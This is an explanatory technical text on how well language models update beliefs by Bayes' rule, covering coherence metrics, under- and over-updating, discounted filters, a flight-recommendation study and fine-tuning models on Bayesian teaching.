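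So the designer should ask for full probabilities over either the answers or the goals, whichever are simpler. In 20 Questions the answer is yes or no and the goal can be any animal, so the prior–likelihood pairing fits better. When Choudhury and colleagues switched BED-LLM to the other pairing, the success rate fell in all 18 combinations of model and target set. GPT-4o's rate fell from 93% to 70% on animals, from 86% to 55% on celebrities and from 64% to 26% on things. They considered the other pairing unworkable for film preferences, where each goal was a paragraph about somebody's taste.

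The prior–likelihood pairing has two further advantages. It lets the designer replace the model's prior, as BED-LLM does with its filtered list of equally weighted candidates, whereas the data–estimation pairing contains a prior only implicitly. Also, in the data–estimation pairing, the belief about the goal can depend on which question the assistant is considering. For example, the kitchen assistant's implied probability for cocoa is 0.40 while it considers asking "Sweet or savoury?" but might be 0.35 while it considers "Hot or cold?", although the visitor has said nothing in either case.

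The argument reverses when the answer is more complex than the goal. If a visitor can say anything but wants one of three drinks, a model may be better at dividing probability among the drinks than among all possible sentences. Choudhury and colleagues avoid this case by allowing only multiple-choice questions. The reversed argument is stronger for choosing a question than for interpreting a remark, because once the visitor has spoken, a designer needs only the probability of that one sentence under each goal.

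### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how closely the two routes agree. For two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and a piece of evidence $e$, they compute an expected and an observed update:

$$\Delta_{\text{exp}} = \log\frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid B)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{obs}} = \log\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} - \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

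The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient compares two updates for each pair of hypotheses and piece of evidence, using probabilities that all come from the same model. The first is the change in the log-odds between the hypotheses from prior to posterior, and the second is the log of the likelihood ratio. For a Bayesian agent, the two would be equal in every case. The coefficient is the correlation between them over many cases.

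One set of cases, about novelists, resembles inferring a preference from a remark. For the prior, the researchers take the sequence probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". For the posterior, they insert "I prefer reading social observers" before that sentence and measure the probability of the name again. For the likelihood, they put the sentence about Austen first and measure the probability of "social observers". GPT-4o wrote the material for ten categories, each with at least five candidates, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations. Within a category, every candidate's name was supposed to have the same number of tokens, so that length would not matter. This made 6,460 combinations.

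Imran and colleagues tested pretrained models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters and no later training as assistants. The coefficients ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and they rose with model size (a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the parameter count). The models' probabilities moved in the expected direction in 64% to 76% of cases. Some of the other cases may be harmless, because the researchers deliberately included evidence that favoured none of the candidates.

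The update slopes were much worse, at 0.30 to 0.48. Evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by only about three at a slope of 0.48, and by two at a slope of 0.30. If the prior probability of cocoa is 0.3 and "I'd like something sweet" is evidence of this strength, the remark would raise the probability to 0.56 at the higher slope or 0.46 at the lower one, while the model's own likelihoods imply 0.81.

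Correlation can be high even when the slope is low, because correlation ignores scale. In the four made-up remarks below, cocoa and noodles have equal priors, and updates are in base-10 logarithms.

| Remark | Expected update | Observed update | Cocoa, by Bayes' rule | Cocoa, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Something salty" | −2 | −0.8 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| "I skipped lunch" | −1 | −0.4 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
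| "It's cold out" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| "Something sweet" | 2 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The points lie exactly on a line, so the correlation is 1, but the slope is 0.4 and every update is too small. Correlation would also miss a constant bias. If each observed update were 0.5 higher, the correlation would still be 1, even though "I skipped lunch" would then slightly raise the probability of cocoa.

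Imran and colleagues accepted this limitation because an alternative they considered, the squared difference between the expected and actual updates, has two problems. A model that gives every token the same probability gets a perfect score of zero, because both of its updates are zero. The score also penalises models with larger updates. If a model's expected update is 1 and its actual update is 0.4, the squared error is 0.36. If the updates are 2 and 0.9, they are proportionally closer, but the squared error is 1.21.

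The choice of score may determine whether larger models look better or worse. An earlier version of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* used the error-based score, and a co-author's summary of it reports that larger models deviated more from Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, and Imran and colleagues suspect that an error-based score caused this result too.

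### Whether the likelihood is to blame

The slope is a ratio with the expected update in the denominator, so a slope below 1 may come from an expected update that is too large rather than from a fault in the posterior. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower when the evidence text was more improbable. They suggest that the low slopes are related to the evidence being far less probable than the candidates' names, but they leave the cause open. Some of their evidence is 20 or 30 words long, while the names are at most a few tokens, so the style of the evidence could inflate the likelihood ratio, as it did for the chatty message about cocoa.

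Even errors with no preferred direction would lower the slope. Suppose a model's posterior moves exactly as it should, by $s$, but its log-likelihood ratio is $s + n$, where $n$ is unrelated noise. A line fitted to the observed updates against the expected ones then has

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(n)}, \qquad \text{correlation} = \sqrt{\text{slope}}.$$

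If the noise varies as much as the real evidence does, the slope is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.71. The largest Qwen model had a slope of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.74. These results are close to what a perfect posterior and a noisy likelihood would produce, but a somewhat noisy posterior that updates too little could also produce them.

Evidence with a known likelihood can help separate these explanations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) had models play a repeated game against an opponent of one of two types, each with known probabilities of choosing action A or B. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 20%, each A is evidence of 4 to 1, whatever likelihoods the model itself assigns. The study asked the models for their beliefs and also trained a linear classifier to recover the opponent's type from a model's internal activity. For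 Llama 3.1 70B, the slope of the beliefs recovered by the classifier began near 1 and later fell below 1. Under-updating therefore still appears in longer games even when the likelihood is known exactly. However, the classifier was trained on the correct answers, so its output measures the information available inside the model, which may differ from what the model would report.

Another way is to leave the likelihood out of the test. The averaging check that Yamin and colleagues ran on patients' age groups also works for a person's possible answers $a$:

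$$P(g) = \sum_a P(a)\,P(g \mid a).$$

The kitchen assistant fails this check because it gives cocoa a probability of 0.30 now but expects to give it 0.40 on average after the visitor answers. If it expects its probability for cocoa to rise, it should already have raised it. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* applies the same identity to populations by asking a model about smaller and smaller subgroups and comparing the weighted average of its estimates with its estimate for everyone. Models violated the martingale property, a related requirement on successive predictions, in the artificial tasks of *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model answers the same question repeatedly, its probabilities drift at first and then settle.

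Under-updating is common in these studies but not universal. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked the beliefs of reasoning models as they chose experiments and received results. The models updated more on new data than a rational agent would.

### Overconfident by one route, sluggish by the other

The same model can err in both directions at once. Suppose a visitor makes three separate remarks, each of which is really evidence of 3 to 1 for cocoa. The model's likelihoods exaggerate and put each remark at 10 to 1. Its stated posterior is cautious and treats each as 2 to 1. Starting from even odds, the results are:

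| Route | Odds for cocoa | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| multiplied likelihoods | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |
| correct posterior | 27 to 1 | 0.964 |
| stated posterior | 8 to 1 | 0.889 |

An assistant that acts once a goal's probability reaches 0.99 would act too early if it used the first number, and one with a threshold of 0.95 would ask an unnecessary question if it used the last. The update slope is 0.30, because $\log 2$ is 30% of $\log 10$, but the stated posterior makes 63% of the correct update, so the slope overstates how much the model under-updates about the visitor. The slope also doesn't show that the likelihoods are exaggerated.

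*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a scenario in which a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and one of them recently performed surgery. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so Bayes' rule requires a posterior of 100% that the person who performed surgery is the doctor. Claude's median stated posterior was 95% when the question about likelihoods came last, but all 210 of its stated posteriors were exactly 100% when that question came first, presumably because its 0% answers were already in the conversation. GPT-4o's stated posteriors also tended to be lower than the ones computed with Bayes' rule.

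Claude did better on the coherence test when it stated 100%. But 95% may well be the more sensible answer, because some nurses do take part in operations and no later evidence can lower a probability of 100%. People who answered the same questions generally allowed that some nurses perform surgery, and their stated posteriors came close to the computed ones without reaching 100%.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) shrinks the evidence by a fixed factor, $\alpha$, to correct forecasts of future events. It adds up log-likelihood ratios from a language model, multiplies the sum by $\alpha$, and adds the result to the prior log-odds. For the three remarks above, $\alpha = \log 3 / \log 10 = 0.48$ would recover the correct 27 to 1. The paper fitted $\alpha$ to the same sample of questions it used for the comparison, so the results may overstate how well the method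 works. It also warns that nothing guarantees the likelihoods are correctly specified. A single factor can fix a uniform exaggeration, but it would not help in the nurses example, where the evidence is infinite and remains so when multiplied by any positive $\alpha$.

### Which route predicts better

Deciding which of a model's probabilities to trust requires cases with known outcomes, because comparing the probabilities with one another can't show which are right. Two studies that used such cases reached different conclusions.

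Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, used medical records with diabetes diagnoses. They randomly split each patient's measurements into two groups, asked a model for the probability of diabetes given the first group (the prior), and asked again after revealing the second (the posterior). They also asked how probable the second group of measurements was if the patient had diabetes and if the patient did not, and used the answers to compute what the posterior should have been. The average squared difference between the stated and computed posteriors ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for the worst of seven models, which corresponds to typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points.

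For six of the seven models, all but GPT-4o, the stated posterior predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the computed one. It was even less accurate than the stated prior, so the additional measurements made the predictions worse. The researchers took each probability from a forced one-letter answer, which may push the numbers towards 0 and 1. But the prior came from the same kind of answer, so the format alone doesn't easily explain the drop in accuracy from prior to posterior.

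Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Filbry and colleagues describe the method as eliciting a model's prior and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, multiplying them, and measuring the KL divergence between the result and the model's updated belief. Chen and colleagues call the deviation from Bayes' rule the information processing gap. Some ways of updating were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian computation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' own probabilistic models of the world are misspecified, meaning that the priors or likelihoods used in the exact computation are wrong.

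KL divergence, one measure of such a gap, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, so its value depends on which distribution supplies the weights. Suppose the computed posterior for cocoa is 0.81 and the model states 1. Weighting by the model's distribution gives a divergence of 0.21 nats. Weighting by the computed posterior gives infinity, because the model assigns noodles a probability of zero when their computed probability is 0.19. Filbry and colleagues weight by the computed posterior in their own tests, to discourage models from discarding hypotheses too early. They replace zeros with one in a million, which would make the divergence in this example 2.1 nats.

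The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the studies used different tasks and read the probabilities in different ways. If a model's likelihoods are roughly right, multiplying them avoids the errors the model makes when it updates by itself, as seems to have happened with the diabetes records and the yes-or-no questions about animals. If the likelihoods are badly wrong, multiplying them carries the full error into the posterior, while a model that updates too little by itself may happen to offset it. This gives a designer who wants to infer people's goals some reason to multiply likelihoods when the answers are short and clear, and to be more careful with long, free-form remarks.

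Reasoning before answering can bring the posterior a model states into line with the one implied by its prior and likelihood. Filbry and colleagues found that models without reasoning violated Bayes' rule, while modern reasoning models stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. But a model that estimates that 0% of nurses perform surgery, and reasons correctly from there, will be 100% certain that someone who performs surgery is not a nurse, even if some nurses do.

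## Updating too little on repeated evidence

Most of the tests in the last section measured how far a model's probabilities moved after a piece of evidence. But people usually reveal what they want over many small choices. An assistant that updates too little after each choice could still end up close to the truth if its small updates add up. In Qiu and colleagues' flight-recommendation task, the updates mostly didn't add up.

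### The flight task

Qiu and colleagues simulated 624 users who book flights. Each flight has four features, which are departure time, duration, number of stops and price, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each user gives every feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 0 means indifference to price. The user multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and picks the flight with the highest total. The 624 users cover all $5^4 = 625$ combinations of weights except the one where every weight is 0.

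Each interaction lasts five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees three flights and recommends one, and the user says which flight they prefer. According to the prompt, the user's preferences stay the same throughout. After every round, the researchers also ask the assistant for recommendations on 100 new sets of three flights, without revealing the answers. They ask these questions in separate branches, so the main conversation doesn't include them. The assistant's accuracy is the share of the 100 sets on which it picks the user's favourite. Random guessing would get 33%.

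### The Bayesian Assistant

The Bayesian Assistant, a short program that computes the exact posterior for this task, first gives every candidate set of weights a probability of 1/624. The likelihood of a choice is 1 if the chosen flight has the highest total under a candidate's weights and 0 otherwise. So after each choice, the program eliminates the candidates with likelihood 0 and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1.

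Suppose the three flights are alike except in price and the user takes the cheapest. That rules out the 250 candidates with a positive weight on price, and each of the remaining 374 now has a probability of 1/374. Candidates who don't care about price survive, because a tie is compatible with any choice. (Strictly, they would pick the cheapest flight only a third of the time, which the 0-or-1 likelihood ignores.)

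To recommend a flight, the program averages the surviving candidates' weights and picks the flight with the highest total under those averages. In the example, the average weight on price is −0.50 and the other three averages are 0, so the program would recommend the cheapest flight in the next set.

The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rises from 58% after one round to 81% after five. It can't be perfect because five choices don't determine all four weights. It also picks the flight with the highest expected total, which isn't always the one the user most likely prefers. A program that picked the flight ranked first by the most remaining candidate sets of weights might score slightly higher.

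### Results for the original models

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| people | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and none was trained to reason at length before answering, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, describe the usual pattern as a plateau after a single interaction. That description overstates what the smallest models learned, since they were only a few points above guessing after the first round. It also doesn't fit Llama 3 70B, which gained 13 points,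 although that only brought it to the level the Bayesian Assistant had reached after one choice.

The human scores come from 720 participants who took the assistant's role for 48 of the simulated users. The participants improved, but they often settled on a simple rule too early. One user cared mainly about leaving early and not at all about price, but the first two flights this user chose happened to be the cheapest. In the third round, 60% of participants recommended the cheapest flight, but the user wanted the 6 a.m. one. The Bayesian Assistant can avoid this mistake because it keeps every explanation that still fits the user's choices.

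According to van Steenkiste and Linzen, language models also fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Before seeing any choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted that users would prefer cheap, short and early flights. Gemma 2 9B mostly predicted no preference, except for fewer stops. Gemma's final accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's weights and the average weights it gave at the start, while the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy did not fall with distance. When Qiu and colleagues kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those reported by real people, Gemma's accuracy rose to around 60%. A user with common preferences could therefore get good recommendations from a model that had learned nothing from their choices.

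### Checks on the result

The researchers used Gemma 2 9B to test several simpler explanations for the flat scores. When they prompted the model to estimate each preference and think step by step before recommending a flight, its accuracy was still only 39%. This is a weak test of what reasoning can do, since Filbry and colleagues found that models trained to reason update far more accurately on other tasks.

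Giving the model the rescaled numbers left its accuracy at 36%, so an inability to turn "2 hr 30 min" into a quantity it could compare doesn't explain the result either. The model wasn't just slow to learn, because its accuracy was still 37% after 30 rounds.

Training to follow instructions probably didn't damage an ability that the pretrained model had, because the pretrained and instruction-trained versions both scored 36%. A pretrained model isn't suited to holding a conversation, so the researchers tested both versions on transcripts in which the assistant had already made the right recommendation in every earlier round. The model is also unlikely to have been misled by its own earlier mistakes, because these transcripts contained none.

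A last check varied how much each choice revealed. If $\theta^*$ is the user's true set of weights and the user chooses flight $c$ from the set $O$, the information gained is

$$g = \log P(\theta^* \mid O, c) - \log P(\theta^*).$$

In the example with three prices, the log probability of each possible user who isn't ruled out rises by $\log(624/374)$, or 0.51 nats. Five choices worth 1.2 nats each would multiply the probability of the true weights by about 400, from 1/624 to 0.65. For each round, the researchers picked one of 5,000 random sets of flights that gave the information gain they wanted. The Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect with highly informative sets, but Gemma's accuracy did not depend on how informative the sets were.

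### Failing to infer and failing to use

A model can make a wrong recommendation because its belief about the user is wrong or because it fails to apply a correct belief. To distinguish these causes, Qiu and colleagues asked the models directly about the user, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" For the open models, they used scored ratings. They then used ordinary code to compute the recommendation from the answers, just as the Bayesian Assistant computes it from its posterior.

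| Assistant | Accuracy, asked for a flight | Accuracy, computed from beliefs | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 48% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 47% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% | 53% |
| people | 47% | 45% | 42% |

Gemma's recommendations did not use all the information in its answers about the user. Recommendations that code computed from those answers were 11 points more accurate. The beliefs Gemma stated were still poor, since the same code reaches 81% accuracy with the correct posterior. They also did not improve with more evidence, and after 30 rounds the recommendations computed from them were 43% accurate.

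The researchers then wrote the Bayesian Assistant's posterior into the conversation, so Gemma no longer had to infer the user's preferences. The accuracy of Gemma's own recommendations rose by only one point, to 38%, while the accuracy of recommendations computed from its reported beliefs rose to 62%. Repeating the supplied percentages should have raised the second figure to about 81%, because the code that computes those recommendations needs only the average weight for each feature. Gemma therefore reported the preferences imperfectly and hardly used them in its own recommendations. The researchers acknowledge that presenting the posterior another way might have worked better. But with this model, repairing only the inference would have barely improved the recommendations.

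The computed accuracy also depends on how the researchers measure a model's beliefs. It was 41% when Gemma wrote out a percentage for each of the five ratings, and 48% when the researchers scored the ratings using its token probabilities. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to write out their percentages because the researchers could not see their token probabilities. If the same difference applies to them, the table understates how much these two models had inferred.

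In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a model's internal activity. The probes could not recover the Bayesian Assistant's prior, its posterior or the size of its updates from the original Gemma 2 9B as it did the flight task. The same kind of probe recovered all three from fine-tuned versions of the model, so the method can work.

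This seems to conflict with the 48%, which shows that Gemma's answers held some information about the user. The model may infer a user's preferences only when asked about them, in which case the probes would have missed them because they read its activity while it was choosing a flight. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

### Three ways to fall behind

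"Updating too little" covers several behaviours, which have different consequences in a long conversation. In the flight task, a single choice can rule out a candidate, so these behaviours are easier to compare using weaker evidence. Suppose cocoa and noodles start at even odds and every choice a visitor makes favours cocoa by 3 to 1, independently of the others. The table gives the odds for cocoa.

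| Way of updating | 1 choice | 5 choices | 10 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| full updating | 3 | 243 | 59,049 |
| update slope of 0.4 | 1.6 | 9 | 81 |
| halving the old log-odds before each update | 3 | 8.4 | 8.98 |
| stopping after the first choice | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After five choices, an agent with a slope of 0.4 gives cocoa a probability of 0.90, and one that halves its old log-odds at each update gives it 0.89. Five choices are therefore hardly enough to distinguish them. After ten choices, the probabilities are 0.988 and 0.90, and only the first will keep rising. An assistant that acts once a goal's probability reaches 0.95 would act after three choices with full updating, after seven with a slope of 0.4, and never if it halves its old log-odds.

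For Gemma 2 9B, the 30-round run is evidence against a constant slope. At a slope of 0.4, thirty choices carry as much weight as twelve do under full updating, so accuracy should have risen well above its level at five rounds. The flat scores fit either of the other two patterns, or a model that barely updates at all. The slopes below 1 that Imran and colleagues measured in pretrained models can't distinguish between these explanations, because each was measured from a single piece of evidence rather than a series.

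In the strategic games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the correlation between the models' updates and the Bayesian ones weakened as the games went on, both for the beliefs the models stated and for those recovered from their internal activity. A constant slope between the two sets of updates would have left that correlation unchanged.

### Forgetting old evidence

Halving the old log-odds is a special case of what statisticians call a discounted filter. Before each update, the filter raises the old posterior to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which flattens it:

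$$P_t(\theta) \propto P(d_t \mid \theta)\,P_{t-1}(\theta)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a hypothesis and $d_t$ is the newest observation. If $L_t$ is the log-odds between two hypotheses and $\ell_t$ is the weight of the new evidence, this becomes

$$L_t = \gamma L_{t-1} + \ell_t.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the filter is Bayesian. With $\gamma < 1$, if every observation has the same weight $\ell$, the log-odds approach a ceiling of $\ell/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the ceiling is twice the weight of one observation, or odds of 9 to 1 in the example. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is ten times that weight, or odds of 59,049 to 1, so mild forgetting does little harm.

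Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, fitted $\gamma$ to pretrained and instruction-trained versions of small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. In one task the model saw 100 rolls of a loaded die, and in the other it saw 100 numbers scattered around an average. Before each observation the researchers read the model's prediction from its token probabilities. They then found the $\gamma$ whose filter came closest to the whole series of predictions. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was below 1 for every model, and lower for the instruction-trained versions. The models' predictions stayed close to the best-fitting filter, at a distance that was typically less than 13% of the total error. This share is approximate because KL divergences don't add up exactly.

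But both tasks changed halfway through. In one, the die favoured a different face after the 50th roll, and in the other, the average moved from 2 to −2. Forgetting old evidence is the right response to such a change, and a Bayesian agent that thought the die might be swapped would do it too. The study shows that a discounted filter describes these models better than one with perfect memory, but not that they would forget when nothing had changed. The prompt in the flight task rules out change, so forgetting there would be an error.

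People's goals fall in between. A shopper may drop one plan for another, but a dairy allergy lasts. Suppose the shopper's first message favours a dairy-free cake by 1,000 to 1 and the next five messages are about candles and icing. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the odds for dairy-free fall to 1.2 to 1. A single discount factor low enough to remove old evidence about an abandoned plan also removes the evidence about the allergy.

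Forgetting also makes the order of the evidence matter. If one remark favours cocoa by 20 to 1 and another by 1.5 to 1, a Bayesian agent reaches 30 to 1 in either order. With $\gamma = 0.5$, hearing the weak remark first gives 24 to 1. Hearing it second lowers the odds from 20 to 1 to 6.7 to 1, even though it favours cocoa. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports a similar effect in models judging a defendant's guilt. Conviction probabilities fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told the models to update by Bayes' rule. Forgetting could explain this, but so could a reasonable suspicion that a prosecutor who offers weak evidence has nothing better.

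### Updating too much

A filter that forgets old evidence moves too little when new evidence agrees with the old and too much when it disagrees. If the odds are 9 to 1 for cocoa and $\gamma = 0.5$, another choice that favors cocoa 3 to 1 leaves the odds at 9 to 1. A choice that favors noodles 3 to 1 lowers them to even, when they should fall only to 3 to 1.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, then saw an answer attributed to a fictional model with a stated accuracy. Opposing advice moved its confidence by 2.58 times the Bayesian amount on average, and supporting advice by about 1.1 times. If the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should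 fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and the model would switch to the other answer. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because it would also make supporting advice count for too little.

In the same experiment, the model also changed its answer less often when the prompt showed its first answer (13.1% of cases) than when that answer was hidden (32.5%). An assistant that has already told the user "you seem to want noodles" may therefore be less likely to revise that guess than one that made it without saying so.

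Models can also give the prior too little weight. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a paper on a system that searches for scientific hypotheses, a model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis read 25 facts that supported it and 25 that contradicted it. The model's belief fell to 0.51, although balanced evidence should leave a belief roughly unchanged. Combining the prior with the evidence explicitly gave 0.74. A discounted filter would behave similarly, since even at $\gamma = 0.95$ the prior keeps only 8% of its weight after 50 observations.

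*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* found overreaction in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reasoned before choosing experiments. The test compares how much an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. For a Bayesian agent, the sum of the squared changes in its probabilities equals, on average, the drop in its uncertainty, measured as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If an agent jumps to a conclusion and then reverses it, its beliefs move more than that. Errors in measuring beliefs would make even a rational agent appear to overreact, but the overreaction remained after the researchers subtracted an estimate of this effect. It was strongest at the start, when the first results moved beliefs about three times as much as later results did.

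According to the same paper, earlier researchers found that models stuck to their priors when they knew a lot about the subject and kept reasoning without new data, as in forecasting events. Models overreacted when they had no useful prior and the signals were weak, as in guessing games with cards. Choosing experiments combines rich prior knowledge with a few noisy results, and the models in the study overreacted on this task. An assistant early in a conversation with a new user is in a similar position, though the study did not test inferences about people's goals.

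Whether people update too much or too little may also depend on the strength of the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. They suggest that people can't judge exactly how informative a signal is, so they treat its strength as closer to average than it is. For example, if average evidence is 3 to 1 and a person takes the geometric mean of that and the true strength, they will treat evidence of 1.2 to 1 as 1.9 to 1, and evidence of 30 to 1 as 9.5 to 1.

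Gemma was insensitive to how much each choice revealed. An assistant with the same problem could infer too much from a user's choice between three nearly identical flights, and too little from the user paying $600 more to avoid a stop.

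## Training a model to update like a Bayesian

Changing the prompt helped the models little in the flight task, so Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B), each on dialogues in which another assistant made the recommendations. How much the models learned depended on the information that assistant had.

### Two teachers

The researchers generated ten five-round dialogues for each of the 624 simulated users, or 6,240 in total. In each round, the user asks for the best of three flights, the assistant names one in a fixed sentence, and the user confirms it or names the flight they prefer. In oracle teaching, the assistant has access to the user's preferences and always names the flight the user will choose. In Bayesian teaching, the Bayesian Assistant names its best guess based on the user's choices so far and is often wrong in the early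 rounds.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the next token in each dialogue more probable. Qiu and colleagues computed the loss, the penalty that training reduces, only on the assistant's replies, so the models did not learn to imitate users. The replies all have the same wording except for one token, the number of the flight, so almost everything a model can learn from them comes from that token. No dialogue contains a probability or a description of what the user likes.

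| Model | Oracle, round 1 | Oracle, round 5 | Bayesian, round 1 | Bayesian, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 61% | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 62% | 57% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 53% | 55% | 68% |

Before training, all three models scored 36% to 38%, whether they had seen one choice or five. After either kind of teaching, their scores rose as they saw more choices, and Bayesian teaching worked better for every model. After one choice, the models trained this way scored within three points of the Bayesian Assistant's 58%. After five, they scored 5 to 13 points below the assistant's 81% and matched its recommendation about 80% of the time.

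Gemma's accuracy now also rose with how much each choice revealed, at least up to a point, and this effect was stronger after Bayesian teaching. The model correctly picked the 6 a.m. flight for the traveller who cared about leaving early, a case most human participants got wrong.

### Why wrong guesses can teach more than right answers

The Bayesian Assistant is a better teacher than the oracle, even though roughly 40% of its replies are wrong and none of the oracle's are. A likely reason is that a model can't learn to predict something that its evidence doesn't determine.

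Suppose that, among users who made the same first choice, 50% will take flight A from the next set, 30% flight B and 20% flight C. The Bayesian Assistant recommends A every time. The oracle recommends the flight each user will take, so its replies follow those percentages. A model trained on these replies has the lowest loss when its probabilities match the percentages, and A is still its top choice. With unlimited data, oracle teaching should therefore lead to the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant's.

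But with 3,993 possible flights, the same history almost never occurs twice in 6,240 dialogues. If a model sees this particular history only once, there is an even chance that the reply is B or C, which the user's earlier choice gives no reason to expect. The model may then learn to predict that reply from a feature of the dialogue that matches it only by chance. The oracle's labels are therefore noisy relative to the evidence the model has.

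Qiu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. They found that training on more examples brought no significant improvement, which counts against the explanation if the same is true of training on the oracle's replies. They did test two rival explanations on Gemma.

One possible explanation was that mistakes in the training data stop a model from memorising it. To test this, the researchers replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with random wrong flights. Gemma's final accuracy after training on this data was only 45%, so mistakes in general don't help. The Bayesian Assistant's mistakes are different because they follow from the user's earlier choices.

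The other was that the Bayesian Assistant passes on a correct prior, since both it and the test give all 624 users equal probability. The researchers therefore trained Gemma on two more versions of the assistant. Final accuracy was 71% with a prior taken from Gemma's own initial beliefs about users, and 66% with the opposite of those beliefs. The correct prior helps, but even the worst prior led to higher accuracy than the oracle's 61%.

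Neither control rules out the simpler explanation that training on the Bayesian model's dialogues helps because they contain corrections. The user never corrects the assistant in the oracle's dialogues, so a model trained on them sees no corrections until the test, which has many. The dialogues with random mistakes do contain corrections, but their labels are also worse, so we can't tell from Gemma's 45% whether seeing corrections is enough.

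### Recommending and reporting

Two of the models became better at describing the user, even though the replies never do so. Qiu and colleagues again asked the models to rate the user's preferences, then used ordinary code to compute recommendations from those ratings. After Bayesian teaching, these recommendations were 72% accurate for both Gemma and Llama, up from 48% for Gemma and 47% for Llama. After oracle teaching, they were 64% accurate for Gemma and 66% for Llama.

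For Qwen, the figure rose only from 34% to 36%, although its own recommendations had improved to 68%. It had learned to act on a user's preferences but not to report them, so training it would have done little for a designer who wants probabilities to use in Bayes' rule.

The researchers also trained a version of Gemma to state the ratings that the Bayesian Assistant considered most probable, without showing it any recommendations. When the code made recommendations from Gemma's ratings, they were 79% accurate, close to the assistant's 81%, while Gemma's own were 55% accurate. After training on both ratings and recommendations, the code's recommendations were 79% accurate and Gemma's were 78%. Training on one skill improves the other somewhat, but a model needs training on both to do both well.

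### Transfer to other products

To test whether the models had learned something general about updating, Qiu and colleagues first varied the number of flight features from two to eight, adding ones such as checked bags that were not in the training data. Both kinds of teaching still helped a great deal, and the gap between the models and the Bayesian Assistant widened only moderately as features were added.

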